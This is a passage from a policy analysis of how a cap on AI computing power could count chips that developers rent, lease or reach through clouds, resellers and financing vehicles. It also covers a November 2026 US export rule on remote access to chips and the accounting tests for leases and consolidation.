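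Another approach is to require the company to declare its total, which the regulator would check against providers' records. The company knows all its contracts, including foreign ones that a US register would miss, and a false declaration would itself be an offense. This would probably be the cheapest method for the dozen or so companies that a cap might affect.

### Chips outside the cloud

Even complete cloud records would not show that the example company is over the cap:

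| Records joined | H100e shown |
| --- | --- |
| One cloud | 200,000 |
| Both clouds | 400,000 |
| Also the investor's cluster | 450,000 |
| Also the company's and its subsidiary's own chips | 600,000 |
| Also the leased data center | 800,000 |

The total passes 500,000 only when the register includes chips the company runs itself. KYC depends on an independent provider with little reason to lie, and a company running its own chips has no such provider. Egan and Heim raise the possibility of making companies keep the same records on their internal use, though they think this would probably need new legal authority. Heim and colleagues add that a provider may collude with a developer it owns or has invested in, and recommend inspections, protection for whistleblowers and rules to keep the two independent. The same concern applies to the investor's cluster, because the investor gains if the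 company grows.

### Resellers and subletting

A reseller rents capacity from a cloud provider and rents it out again. If the provider reports the reseller as its customer and the reseller reports its own customers, adding up the reports counts the same chips twice. If the reseller reports nothing, the chips are counted toward the reseller's total, and the total for the company actually using them is too low.

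One solution is to count chips against the last customer in the chain and require each reseller to identify its customers. If a reseller cannot or will not identify them, the chips could count toward its own total. Under a cap of 500,000 H100e, a reseller with 600,000 would then exceed the cap unless it named the users of at least 100,000, which gives it a stronger incentive than a fine for missing paperwork.

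Subletting by a developer is harder to treat fairly. Suppose the example company sublets 100,000 of its rented H100e to a startup. Its cloud providers would still bill it for 400,000, though it could use only 300,000. Deducting the sublet chips would be accurate if the startup were independent and had a long lease. But if the company could take the chips back at a week's notice, or the startup did contract research for it, the deduction would let it keep a reserve outside the cap. A regulator would have to read the sublease, because neither company's bill would show the sublease's terms.

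### Access to a finished model

Instead of renting chips, many businesses send questions or tasks to a finished model and pay for the amount of text it processes. The KYC proposals don't cover these businesses. Heim and colleagues exclude services that offer ready-made models, and the Commerce Department's rule covered only customers who could run software that was not "predefined".

There are good reasons not to count a customer who only uses an AI model through an interface as holding computing power. The provider chooses the chips, can reassign them a moment later, and does not let the customer train a new model from scratch on them. Counting every chatbot user would also be absurd. But such a customer can run thousands of AI agents that write code and carry out research, an activity that advocates of a cap want to limit.

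The exclusion would also make it easy for developers to get under the cap by restructuring. The example company could end its two cloud contracts and license its models to the same clouds, which would run them on the same 400,000 H100e and sell the output to the public and back to the company. Its total by use would fall from 800,000 to 400,000 H100e, below the cap, but its researchers and customers would notice little difference.

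A cap could count capacity that a provider reserves for one customer, even if the customer reaches it only through an interface. For other large customers, the provider could estimate the share of its fleet that their requests occupy. A customer whose tasks took up 2% of a fleet of 500,000 H100e would be counted as holding 10,000 H100e. The January 2026 rule on China restricted access to trained algorithms separately from access to chips. That works for keeping out prohibited users, but it doesn't produce a number that a regulator can add to a company's total.

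## The November 2026 US rule on chips used remotely

Since November 19, 2026, a US export rule has restricted AI chips according to who uses them, even remotely. It applies when data centers outside the United States supply computing power to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule does not cap the total computing power such a company may use. But it covers chips that a customer only rents, whereas the Diffusion Rule's totals and the Treasury's 50 percent rule both depended on ownership.

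### How Chinese companies could rent what they could not buy

In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued an advisory opinion stating that its export rules did not cover supplying computing power over a network. The bureau reaffirmed that view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It also held that no export took place when a foreign customer ran a program on a US server but could not download it or obtain its code. Similarly, a customer who rents a chip receives the results of its calculations, while the chip stays where it is.

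Since late 2023, exporters have needed a US license to supply advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips are going to a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's regulation gives the example of a Chinese cloud provider operating abroad. A Chinese company therefore needed US permission to fill a data center in Malaysia with its own chips, but could rent the same number from a Malaysian company without permission.

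Newspapers have reported two large rentals of this kind. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai, had arranged to use about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips owned by the Indonesian telecom company Indosat and located in Jakarta. A month later the Financial Times reported that the Chinese internet company Tencent had access to most of about 15,000 Blackwell chips through Datasection, a Japanese company. At roughly two and a half H100e per chip, INF Tech's rental came to about 5,800 H100e, and Datasection's chips came to about 37,500 H100e in total.

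The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, is meant to close this gap by letting the Commerce Department control remote access to a chip much as it controls exports. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate.

The November rule attaches a condition to the export of the chips themselves, rather than treating every rental as an export. According to Wiley, it narrows the 2009 position without entirely overturning it.

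### The license requirement

Under the new rule, anyone who exports advanced chips, or passes them on abroad, needs a license if they have "knowledge" that the chips are going to a data center that will give a significant volume of computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" as 12,000,000 TPP.

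The threshold equals about 758 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each, or roughly 300 Blackwell chips. Nvidia sells many of its Blackwell chips in racks of 72, so a data center would cross the threshold with its fifth rack. INF Tech's rental filled 32 racks. DeepSeek has said that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips that match the H100 in computing speed, which is 2.7 times the threshold.

The threshold limits computing speed, regardless of how long a rental lasts. A customer that rents 800 H100s for one day exceeds it, while one that rents 700 for a year does not, even though the second can perform more than 300 times as many operations. A holdings cap would also limit speed regardless of duration.

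The rule published by the Bureau of Industry and Security applies to data centers "wherever located" and depends on where the customer has its headquarters. A data center in Japan or Germany therefore needs to check its customers as carefully as one in Malaysia. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes the rule as covering data centers in embargoed countries.

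Data centers in the United States appear to be an exception, because delivering an Nvidia chip to Virginia is not an export. If so, a Chinese company could still rent 10,000 H100s there without anyone needing a license. The government has more power over providers in the United States than over those abroad, but the rule that would have made US providers verify the identity of foreign customers appears never to have taken effect.

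Officials will consider license applications case by case, with no fixed maximum. By contrast, the January 2026 rule on exports to China limited total shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the volume that US customers received, according to the Federal Register. Chips that a Chinese company rents in Japan would not count toward that limit, because they are shipped to Japan.

### Adding up customers and sites

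The rule's effect depends heavily on whether the 12,000,000 TPP threshold applies to all of a data center's Chinese customers together or to each of them separately. The bureau's own summary refers in one place to computing power for "companies" from the listed countries and in another to computing power for "an entity". The two law firms also differ, with Wiley describing a threshold for an entity and Morrison Foerster one for companies.

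Adding the customers together seems the more likely reading. Morrison Foerster applies the threshold to the access provided at a data center, and advises operators to consider keeping the computing power that serves customers from embargoed countries separate from the rest. But an operator with many small Chinese customers could reasonably argue from the singular wording that each customer should be counted separately.

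The threshold can also apply across several sites, because an operator has to add up the computing power it provides across all "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities connected so that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Digital links are enough, so the sites may be in different countries.

Suppose a Chinese customer rents 700 H100s at each of five sites. Each site provides 11.1 million TPP, about 8% below the threshold. If the sites are linked, they count as one, and their total of 55.4 million TPP is more than four and a half times the threshold. Otherwise, nobody needs a license, even though the customer has the same 3,500 H100s.

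The table compares this customer with some others, all based in China, under the two readings.

| Customers | All customers added together | Each customer alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One, with 800 H100s at one site | License | License |
| Ten, with 400 each at one site | License | No license |
| Two subsidiaries of one parent, with 400 each at one site | License | Unclear |
| One, with 700 at each of five linked sites | License | License |
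| One, with 700 at each of five unlinked sites | No license | No license |

Adding customers together removes the need to decide which of them are affiliates, because the two subsidiaries count toward the same total whether or not they have the same parent. This is convenient for a control aimed at a whole country's companies, but it would not work for a holdings cap, which has to attribute chips to each company separately. It would treat ten independent startups with 400 H100s each as one company with 4,000.

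Keeping the sites unlinked would slow the customer's large training runs. At a fifth of their peak 8-bit speed, 3,500 linked H100s could complete a run of 10^25 operations in about 12 weeks, while a single site with 700 would need about 14 months. Small experiments and AI agents, however, would lose little from the split.

A customer could also connect the sites itself. If five unrelated operators each rent it 700 H100s and its own software sends results from one site to another, the sites work together even though no operator has linked them, and the operators may not know about one another. A definition based on how facilities are connected fits a cloud company with many data centers better than it fits a customer with many suppliers.

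### Following a chip after its sale

The rule also covers changes in use after the sale. Otherwise, an operator could buy chips for local customers and rent them to a Chinese company a month later. If a data center abroad starts to provide more than the threshold amount to customers from the embargoed countries, its owner, its operator or whoever else makes the transfer needs a license. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even to a company that had no part in the original purchase.

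US export law can therefore treat a change of customer as a transfer, even if the chips stay in the same building with the same owner. A holdings cap based on use would need a similar provision, because a regulator that looked only at sales would miss deals such as Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1.

The rule also covers chips built into other products. US export controls ordinarily exempt a foreign-made product if controlled American content makes up only a small share of its value, often up to a quarter. Under the rule, exporters cannot use that exemption if anyone in the supply chain knows that the product will go to a covered data center. Morrison Foerster calls this a "see-through" provision, because the chips inside a foreign-made server remain subject to the rule. A cap would need the same approach, since the number of H100e in a building does not depend on who assembled the servers.

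Data centers that already provided more than the threshold amount have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". This unusual penalty threatens the operator's supply of new chips but does not plainly make the continued rental an offense, perhaps because the chips were exported before the rule existed. It matters less to an operator that does not plan to expand than to one that buys new chips every year.

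**Earlier deployments.** Morrison Foerster says the rule also makes "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of data centers that served Chinese companies before November. The disagreement is probably about the meaning of "for" in the older requirement, which covered chips for an entity with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. If a Malaysian company bought 10,000 chips because a Chinese customer had already agreed to rent all of them, the government could argue that the chips were for that customer from the start.

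The seller could answer that it delivered the chips to a Malaysian company, and that the bureau had said since 2009 that supplying computing power was not an export. It could also point out that the older regulation's example, a Chinese cloud provider abroad, would have the chips itself.

May 2026 guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) partly supports each side. The bureau reminded exporters that the older requirement still applied, but did not order bona fide data center operators to stop using chips they already had. That permission lasted only until further notice, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* (2026). If the government's view of earlier deployments prevails, some exporters may have broken the law with sales they believed were legal.

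### Headquarters, parents and minority shareholders

The rule covers a customer if either the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company is covered because of its parent. A Shanghai subsidiary of a German carmaker is presumably covered too, because its own headquarters are in China.

Minority shareholders are harder to deal with. Suppose a company headquartered in Singapore rents 50,000 H100e in Japan, about 66 times the threshold. A Chinese investor holds 45% of its shares, and thousands of small shareholders hold the rest. The company has no parent in the ordinary sense, so the rule, read literally, requires no license for the data center.

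The data center's operator must still look into the Chinese stake, because the rule requires "robust due diligence", including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the embargoed countries. If the operator finds that the investor appoints most of the directors, it would be unwise to assume that the investor is not a parent. If it finds only a large, passive stake, the operator has no clear reason under the license test to refuse the customer. If the investor bought another 6%, it would have a majority and would normally be the parent, and all 50,000 H100e would come under the rule.

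It can also be unclear where a company is headquartered. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, calls Megaspeed a Singapore company, while Johnson calls it a Chinese one. US officials suspect Megaspeed of passing on Nvidia chips, some of which may have reached China. A company could also move its headquarters to a country that is not on the list. It would have to move or replace its ultimate parent as well, which is difficult for a large Chinese company but much easier for a startup.

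Applying a holdings cap to every developer would require knowing which companies share an ultimate parent, but not their nationality. The November rule uses the ultimate parent only to decide whether a customer is covered. It does not add up what the parent's subsidiaries rent in different places.

### The exception for recommender systems

The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products an online shop displays or the posts a social network shows. The bureau says it exempted them because they do not pose the same threat to national security as advanced AI models. Without the exception, ordinary Chinese shopping and video services could cross the threshold.

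The exception depends on what the chips are used for, which can change quickly. ByteDance, the Chinese company that developed TikTok, needs computing power for recommendations but also develops language models. If it rents 5,000 H100s for recommendations and uses 1,000 of them at night to train a language model, it is over the threshold for part of each day, and the operator's bills would not show the change.

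Under a cap on American developers, the same exception would matter most to Meta and Google. They would not have to count computing power that has little to do with advanced AI, but a regulator would again have to audit how they allocate computing power internally. A company near its limit would benefit from reporting that as many of its chips as possible run recommender systems.

### The rented chips of the example company

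If the example company had its headquarters in China, each of its rented holdings would far exceed the threshold. The leased data center and the two clouds each provide 200,000 H100e, or about 3.17 billion TPP, which is 264 times the threshold. The investor's cluster of 50,000 H100e provides 792 million TPP, or 66 times the threshold.

The rule would apply even though the company has no shares in the financing vehicle, the clouds or the investor. It would also apply if each cloud spread its 200,000 H100e over ten unlinked sites, because each site would still have 26 times the threshold. The rule therefore covers all 650,000 H100e that a count based on ownership leaves out. The older license requirement covers the 150,000 purchased by the company and its subsidiary, so the two controls together cover all 800,000 H100e that the company uses.

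But the rule works so well here only because the threshold is so low. If lawmakers raised the threshold to 500,000 H100e and kept the method of counting, nobody would need a license:

| Provider | H100e provided | Share of a 500,000 threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Financing vehicle | 200,000 | 40% |
| First cloud | 200,000 | 40% |
| Second cloud | 200,000 | 40% |
| Investor | 50,000 | 10% |
| Total, if a regulator added them | 650,000 | 130% |

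Linking would not help, because a cloud company may link its own sites but has no reason to link them to a competitor's. To turn the rule into a cap, lawmakers would have to keep its treatment of rented chips but add up all the computing power that one customer receives, instead of all that one operator provides.

### Arguments about the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security presents the rule as a matter of consistency, saying in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that remote arrangements should not let companies get around limits on physical shipments. (Under a presidential order, the bureau now writes "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) The text of the rule adds that companies could use rented chips to train and run models for weapons development, espionage and cyberattacks. These dangers depend on what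 a model can do, which is the same whether it was trained in Osaka or Shanghai.

This argument is strong on the choice between renting and buying, because a developer only needs the use of chips to train a model, and owning them doesn't improve the result. It is weaker as an argument for treating the two identically, because a provider can cut off a customer who rents, as Egan and Heim pointed out when they advised against banning rentals. A government that allows supervised rentals can also learn who is training what.

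A license requirement allows that approach, since officials could approve a rental on condition that the provider monitors it. But if they refuse nearly every application, Chinese developers have more reason to rent Chinese-made chips, over which the United States has no such control.

The threshold can also be criticized as too low. A customer with 758 H100s would need more than a year to perform 10^25 operations at a fifth of peak speed, and OpenAI used more than 2,000 times as much computing power at the end of 2025. Many customers just above the threshold will be universities, banks or drug companies with no interest in the most advanced models. But a low threshold makes splitting harder. A Chinese developer would need space at more than 130 unlinked sites to assemble 100,000 H100e without a license.

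Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be important subjects of industry comments, which are due by January 19, 2027. The rule was already in force when the comment period began. The deadline for operators of existing services falls less than a month after the comment period ends, so they have to prepare their applications before they know whether the government will change the method.

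Enforcement will be difficult because the rule applies to small installations. About 760 H100e need less than a megawatt, far too little for satellites to detect reliably. Officials would need records and reports from companies, often in countries where they cannot demand documents. The bureau also has to administer a rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan they had not seen this happen before.

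The government has tried to make up for this in two ways. It has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status under US export controls. It also requires a license for nearly all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. The license requirement lets officials examine a sale beforehand, even if the seller doesn't know who will use the chips. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports.

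Elsewhere the requirement depends on what the seller knows. Under US export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if a seller deliberately avoided finding out. So Nvidia could not safely sell 10,000 chips to an operator whose only announced customer is Chinese and then claim that it had not asked who would use them. But if the operator has no customers yet, or hides a Chinese customer behind a reseller, an honest seller may not have the required knowledge. The operator has that knowledge once it signs the rental contract, but it may be a small foreign company with little to lose.

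Under a holdings cap, whether a chip counts toward a company's total should not depend on the seller's knowledge in this way. A government can instead require developers under its jurisdiction to declare what they rent. The United States has little power to require that of a company in Shanghai, so the November rule puts the duty on everyone who handles the chips before they reach the customer.

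## Leased data centers and financing vehicles

The largest rentals of AI computing power are single contracts worth tens of billions of dollars, and they divide ownership, operation and use in different ways. One company may rent out a whole site while still owning the chips. Another may put its own chips in a building that outside investors own, or keep the building and let investors own the chips. Accountants already have tests for such arrangements, because a company must decide which leased equipment belongs on its balance sheet. A regulator could use those tests for a holdings cap.

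### Colossus 1: renting from a rival

Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1 from SpaceX, which still owns the chips and has a rival AI laboratory. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* puts the capacity at more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 chips, and Epoch AI estimates that this is equivalent to 276,000 H100e. When the companies signed the deal, SpaceX's laboratory was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2, a second site in Memphis.

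SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) calls its contract with Anthropic a cloud services agreement. The contract runs until May 2029, but either side can end it on 90 days' notice. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes a passage from the prospectus that puts the price at $1.25 billion a month for capacity at both Memphis sites. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) puts the total at nearly $45 billion over three years. Because of the notice period, only about $3.75 billion of that is firmly committed at any time.

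The contract may cover many more chips than Colossus 1 holds. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, uses a price of about $3,800 per chip per month for Anthropic's deal. At that price, $1.25 billion a month pays for about 329,000 chips, and roughly 109,000 of them would be at Colossus 2. If so, a regulator who counted only Colossus 1 would miss about a third of the chips Anthropic rents.

The notice period strengthens the case for counting the chips toward SpaceX's total as well as the tenant's, because SpaceX could take back all 276,000 H100e for its own laboratory within three months.

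### Hyperion: investors own the buildings

In October 2025 Meta formed a joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital to build Hyperion, a data center campus in Louisiana. Meta (2025) announced that the funds would own 80% of the venture and Meta 20%, and that they would share about $27 billion of development costs in the same proportions. The money pays for buildings and long-lived power, cooling and connectivity equipment. The announcement does not mention chips, so the venture appears not to own any, and Meta would have to buy or lease them separately.

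Although Meta owns only 20% of the venture, it manages the construction and the property and will lease every facility on the campus. The leases last four years, with options to extend. Leases of this size usually run for at least ten years, according to the real estate news site Bisnow. To make up for the short term, Meta gave the venture a residual value guarantee covering the first 16 years of operation. If Meta ends or does not renew a lease, it may have to make a payment based on the campus's value at that time, up to a fixed maximum.

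Bisnow reports that Hyperion will initially have 2 gigawatts of AI computing. At Colossus 1's ratio of computing power to electricity, that is about 1.6 million H100e, more than three times the example company's cap. Newer chips would provide more. If Meta owns the chips, a simple title test counts all of them toward its total, however the shares in the venture are divided. If the venture owned them, a 25% or 50% ownership threshold would count none of them toward Meta's total.

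### Chips bought for xAI

At Colossus 2, outside investors own chips rather than buildings. Bloomberg Government's *xAI to Raise $20 Billion After Nvidia and Others Boost Round* (2025) reported that a financing vehicle would buy Nvidia processors and rent them to xAI, as SpaceX's laboratory was then called. Verdict, a business news site, reported that the lease would last five years and that the vehicle's debt would be secured by the chips, not by xAI's other assets.

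The investment firm Valor Equity Partners manages the vehicle, and Valor's founder sits on SpaceX's board. tED Magazine's *Apollo Backs $5.4B Valor and xAI Data Center Transaction* describes a $5.4 billion purchase of chips and related equipment, for which funds managed by Apollo led $3.5 billion of financing. Nvidia, which makes the chips, also invested in the vehicle that owns them. The lease is "triple net", meaning the tenant pays for taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent.

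SpaceX lists three equipment leases with Valor, with payments totaling about $20.2 billion, and guarantees the payments itself or through a subsidiary. For the lease signed in January 2026, it recorded a debt of $5.4 billion and payments of $6.6 billion, so a single tenant repays the full amount plus a return. Valor's side owns the chips, but SpaceX has the use of them and pays nearly all the costs.

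Such vehicles may become common. Nvidia has announced partnerships with six investment firms to set up financing platforms meant to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure over time. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 cost $12.9 billion. At the same cost per H100e, $500 billion would pay for about 10.7 million H100e. If the platforms bought chips, a cap based on legal title would count those chips against investment funds that develop no AI.

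### When a contract is a lease

Under US accounting rules, a contract contains a lease if it gives the customer the use of an identified asset, substantially all the economic benefits of using it, and the right to decide how and for what purpose to use it. A contract that meets these conditions contains a lease whatever the contract is called, even if the supplier keeps the machines running.

An asset is not "identified" if the supplier has the right to substitute another one throughout the contract. To prevent sham clauses, this right counts only if the supplier can make the swap in practice and would gain from it. A right to replace broken machines is not enough. If the customer cannot readily tell whether the supplier's right is real, the customer must assume that it isn't. A share of a larger site counts as an identified asset only if it is physically separate, such as a particular hall,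 or makes up nearly all of the site's capacity.

Colossus 1 probably passes this test. Anthropic has all the capacity of a specific site, and Ji's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* describes the access as exclusive. Anthropic also chooses the programs and keeps the rights to its models and data. The main doubt is whether SpaceX is allowed to move Anthropic's work between its two sites. Any capacity Anthropic has at Colossus 2 is less likely to pass, because SpaceX's own laboratory also uses that site and Anthropic's share may not consist of particular machines.

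Meta leases the buildings at Hyperion, but that would matter to a cap on computing power only if the venture also owned the chips. The chips from Valor easily qualify as leased, because they are specific machines in the tenant's own data center and the financing vehicle has no reason to swap them.

A leased chip can appear on the books of both its owner and its tenant. In an operating lease, the common kind, the owner keeps the equipment on its balance sheet and the tenant records a "right-of-use asset" for it. If SpaceX and Anthropic both applied this treatment to a long lease of Colossus 1, the site would appear in both sets of accounts. This would suit a cap that counts chips against both owner and user, but a regulator who wanted to count each chip once would have to choose between the entries.

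### Who consolidates a financing vehicle

A company consolidates another when it includes all of the other's assets and debts in its own accounts. The majority owner usually does this, but the sponsors of a financing vehicle can arrange its shares and debts so that voting rights show little about who controls it. Under US rules, the party that consolidates such a vehicle is the one that both directs the activities that most affect the vehicle's results and bears a significant part of its losses or gains.

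SpaceX's accounts, for example, do not consolidate Stateline Power, a venture that rents generators to the company's data center campus, even though a SpaceX subsidiary owns 49.9% of it. The energy company Solaris owns the rest. SpaceX does not consolidate Stateline because Solaris operates the generators and SpaceX does not control what happens to them after the first rental term.

The Hyperion venture is harder to classify, and Meta's announcement does not settle the question. Meta manages the campus's construction and property, and its guarantee covers some of the loss if the campus falls in value. But the Blue Owl funds own 80% of the equity, and the decisions that matter most to them may be whether to sell the campus or find another tenant if Meta leaves. A small change in the guarantee or the investors' rights could alter the classification, even if the same company still used the buildings.

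SpaceX reported that it had no vehicles of this kind to consolidate at the end of 2025, when the first Valor lease was already in place. Valor's vehicle was therefore not part of the SpaceX group under the consolidation test. The chips were still on SpaceX's balance sheet because of a separate rule on sales.

The subsidiary formally sold the chips to Valor and leased them back. Accountants recognize a sale only if the buyer obtains control of the asset. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk’s best friend could make more than $100 billion*, explains that the subsidiary kept effective control, so Valor was in substance a lender with the chips as collateral. SpaceX calls this a "failed sale-leaseback" and records both the chips and the debt. The length of the lease was probably decisive, because SpaceX expects servers to last five or six years and a five-year lease uses up most or all of that time.

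According to SpaceX's accounts, a company that is now part of SpaceX sold servers and networking equipment to a local municipality in 2024 and then leased them back. The municipality paid with $700 million of bonds that it issued to the company. The deal was meant to reduce taxes and had no effect on the company's balance sheet. A cap based on legal title would have attributed any AI chips in that equipment to the municipality, even though the company was using them.

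| | Colossus 1 | Hyperion | Valor leases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owner of the chips | SpaceX | Probably Meta | Valor's vehicle |
| What a separate vehicle owns | No vehicle | Buildings, power and cooling | Chips |
| User | Anthropic | Meta | SpaceX |
| Lease test points to | Anthropic, for the chips | Meta, for the buildings | SpaceX, for the chips |
| Consolidation test | SpaceX keeps the site in its accounts | Unclear whether Meta consolidates the venture | SpaceX does not consolidate the vehicle |

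### The example company and the substitution clause

A cap could count every chip that a company owns, that its majority-owned subsidiaries own, or that it holds under a lease in the accounting sense. The example company's total then depends on how its cloud contracts describe the machines. The table gives the results in thousands of H100e:

| Holding | Clouds may supply any machines | Clouds reserve particular machines |
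| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) owned outright | 100 | 100 |
| (b) 60% subsidiary | 50 | 50 |
| (c) 40% joint venture | 0 | 0 |
| (d) leased data center | 200 | 200 |
| (e) two clouds | 0 | 400 |
| (f) investor's cluster | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 350 | 750 |

This count excludes the joint venture because only the other partner uses its chips. It also excludes the investor's cluster, on the assumption that the investor can choose which machines run the company's programs. If the investor's contract with the company named particular machines too, the total would be 800,000, the same as in a count by use.

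When the company reserves particular machines, its total is 750,000 H100e, 50% over the cap of 500,000. Suppose each cloud provider then adds a clause that allows it to move the company's programs to any of its equivalent machines. If the clause is genuine, the total falls to 350,000, 30% below the cap. The company can still use 400,000 H100e from the cloud providers whenever it wants, at the same speed and price. If only one provider adds the clause, the total is 550,000.

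The accounting safeguards would stop some of this. The owner of the leased data center could not rely on a substitution clause because it has no second site with 200,000 H100e to offer. But a large cloud company may have millions of chips, and it gains from moving customers around because this lets it fill gaps in its fleet and free up a block of linked machines for someone else. Interrupting a training run to move it is expensive, but with enough notice the company could move the work between runs. The clause could therefore be genuine and still remove 400,000 H100e from the count.

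For a safety limit, it matters little which machines do the work, so it is better to distinguish between reserved and shared capacity. Capacity is reserved if the provider must keep a stated amount available to the customer, using any machines the provider chooses. It is shared if the customer gets only what others leave free. A cap could count reserved capacity in full and shared capacity only when the customer uses it.

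Suppose a contract guarantees a developer 150,000 H100e and offers up to 100,000 more when the cloud has room. If the cloud provider can freely substitute other chips, none of this capacity counts under the lease test. Under a rule based on reserved capacity, 150,000 counts at all times, and up to 250,000 counts when the developer uses the extra capacity. Developers would probably respond by asking for smaller guarantees and relying on clouds that nearly always have room, so a regulator would need records of actual use as well as the contract.

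### Short terms and options to renew

Companies can generally leave leases of 12 months or less off their balance sheets, and SpaceX does so. This matters little to investors, because a short lease commits the company to little future rent. Under a cap, the same exemption would let the example company lease its 200,000 H100e data center for 11 months at a time and never count it toward its total.

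Colossus 1 may already fall under the short-term lease exemption. Under US accounting rules, a lease lasts only as long as at least one side can hold the other to it. The Colossus 1 contract runs for three years, but either side can leave on 90 days' notice, so the accounting term is 90 days if leaving carries no significant penalty. The tenant could then leave one of the largest known rentals of AI chips off its balance sheet.

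Options to renew cause a milder problem. SpaceX follows the usual rule of leaving renewal periods out of a lease's term unless it is reasonably certain to renew. Under that rule, Hyperion's lease term would be four years instead of sixteen or more. The difference is large in dollars but doesn't affect a count of chips, because a chip computes the same amount today under either term.

The lease term can affect a count based on the balance sheet in another way. If the subsidiary had leased Valor's chips for two years with options to extend, the deal might have qualified as a sale for accounting purposes. SpaceX would then have listed the chips as leased rather than as property. A cap would have missed them if it counted only property, but not if it also counted leases of any length.

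A developer could also let a lease end shortly before chips are counted while keeping the right to resume it a week later. To prevent this, a cap could count any chips that a company can call up within, for example, 90 days without the supplier's consent. The same rule could apply to a landlord's right to take chips back, which would count Colossus 1 against SpaceX as well as Anthropic. If the rule applied to every landlord, it would also cover cloud companies that rent by the hour. Drafters might therefore limit it to owners with their own AI laboratories, which would still include Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

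### Capacity that does not exist yet

Accountants record a lease when it begins, meaning when the supplier makes the asset available. Until then the company discloses it separately. At the end of 2025 SpaceX had signed $1.6 billion of leases that had not yet begun, with an average term of 7.2 years.

The gap between signing a contract and getting use of the chips can be short. On June 5, 2026, SpaceX disclosed a contract under which Google pays it $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, according to *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, an investment newsletter by capefearadvisors. A cap that counted chips from signature would have included them in Google's total over the summer, when SpaceX could still use them for its own work.

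Anthropic's larger agreements are for capacity due much further in the future. Its announcement lists up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon, with nearly 1 gigawatt due by the end of 2026, and 5 gigawatts from Google and the chip designer Broadcom, beginning in 2027. At Colossus 1's ratio of H100e to power, 10 gigawatts is about 8 million H100e, or 16 times the example company's cap. If capacity counted from the date an agreement was signed, Anthropic would have been far over such a cap before most of the chips existed.

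Signed capacity may also arrive late or not at all. According to FutureSearch, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab has a partnership with Nvidia to deploy at least 1 gigawatt, but FutureSearch's median forecast for the company's dedicated capacity at the end of 2028 is 0.7 gigawatts. For some contracts, the number of chips is not public. Anthropic describes its agreement with Microsoft and Nvidia as $30 billion of cloud capacity, and DCD's *Anthropic and Nscale in talks for second $45bn deal* gives only a dollar value for Anthropic's August 2026 agreement with the data center company Nscale. To convert these dollar values into numbers of chips, a regulator would need to know the price and the type of chip.

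Counting from the start of the lease avoids these problems but leaves the regulator less room to act, because by then the data center is built and investors have lent money against years of rent. The accounting practice suggests a workable compromise, in which companies report capacity when they sign for it and count it when they can first use it. The regulator could then warn a company years ahead that its contracts would take it over the limit. This would work better if the law required large contracts to let the tenant reduce its order to stay under the limit.

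### Sublet and idle chips

The lease test counts idle chips in full, as do tests based on legal title or billing. If the test measured actual use on the day of counting, a company could lower its total by switching machines off the night before.

A tenant that sublets normally keeps the original lease in its accounts, and the subtenant records its own. If the example company sublets 100,000 H100e from its leased data center to a startup for two years, it still counts all 200,000 and the startup counts 100,000, so those 100,000 are counted twice. A longer chain of leases can cause a chip to be counted more than twice. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft gets some computing power from smaller cloud companies and rents it to its own customers. The small cloud company, Microsoft and the customer could each count the same machines.

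A regulator that relied on companies' accounts to attribute computing power would not have to judge whether a subtenant was truly independent, but a company that had sublet capacity for the rest of its lease would still have to count it.

### Rules made for investors

The accounting tests have practical advantages that a new rule would lack. Large companies already apply them to their contracts, outside auditors check the results, and securities law punishes false statements. The rules have also had to deal with the kind of restructuring that a cap would encourage, because companies can make their debts look smaller by keeping leased equipment off their books. According to Roytburg, PwC, which audits SpaceX, refused to treat the Valor deals as normal leases, and this put billions of dollars of debt on SpaceX's balance sheet. If a cap had used the same test, the chips would have counted against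 SpaceX even though Valor held title to them.

Investors mainly need to know what a company owes and what its assets will earn, while a regulator needs to know how much computing a developer can do. The two questions usually have similar answers for a five-year lease of particular chips. The answers differ for a 90-day rental, which creates little debt but can be long enough for a large training run. They also differ for substitutable cloud capacity, which an investor can reasonably see as a service, like electricity, because the customer doesn't depend on any particular machine.

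Balance sheets also measure leased equipment in dollars rather than computing power. The equipment may include buildings, generators and old chips, and its recorded value falls every year through depreciation. An H100 that has lost four-fifths of its book value still computes as fast as a new one. The regulator would need a separate list of the chip types and numbers behind the accounting totals.

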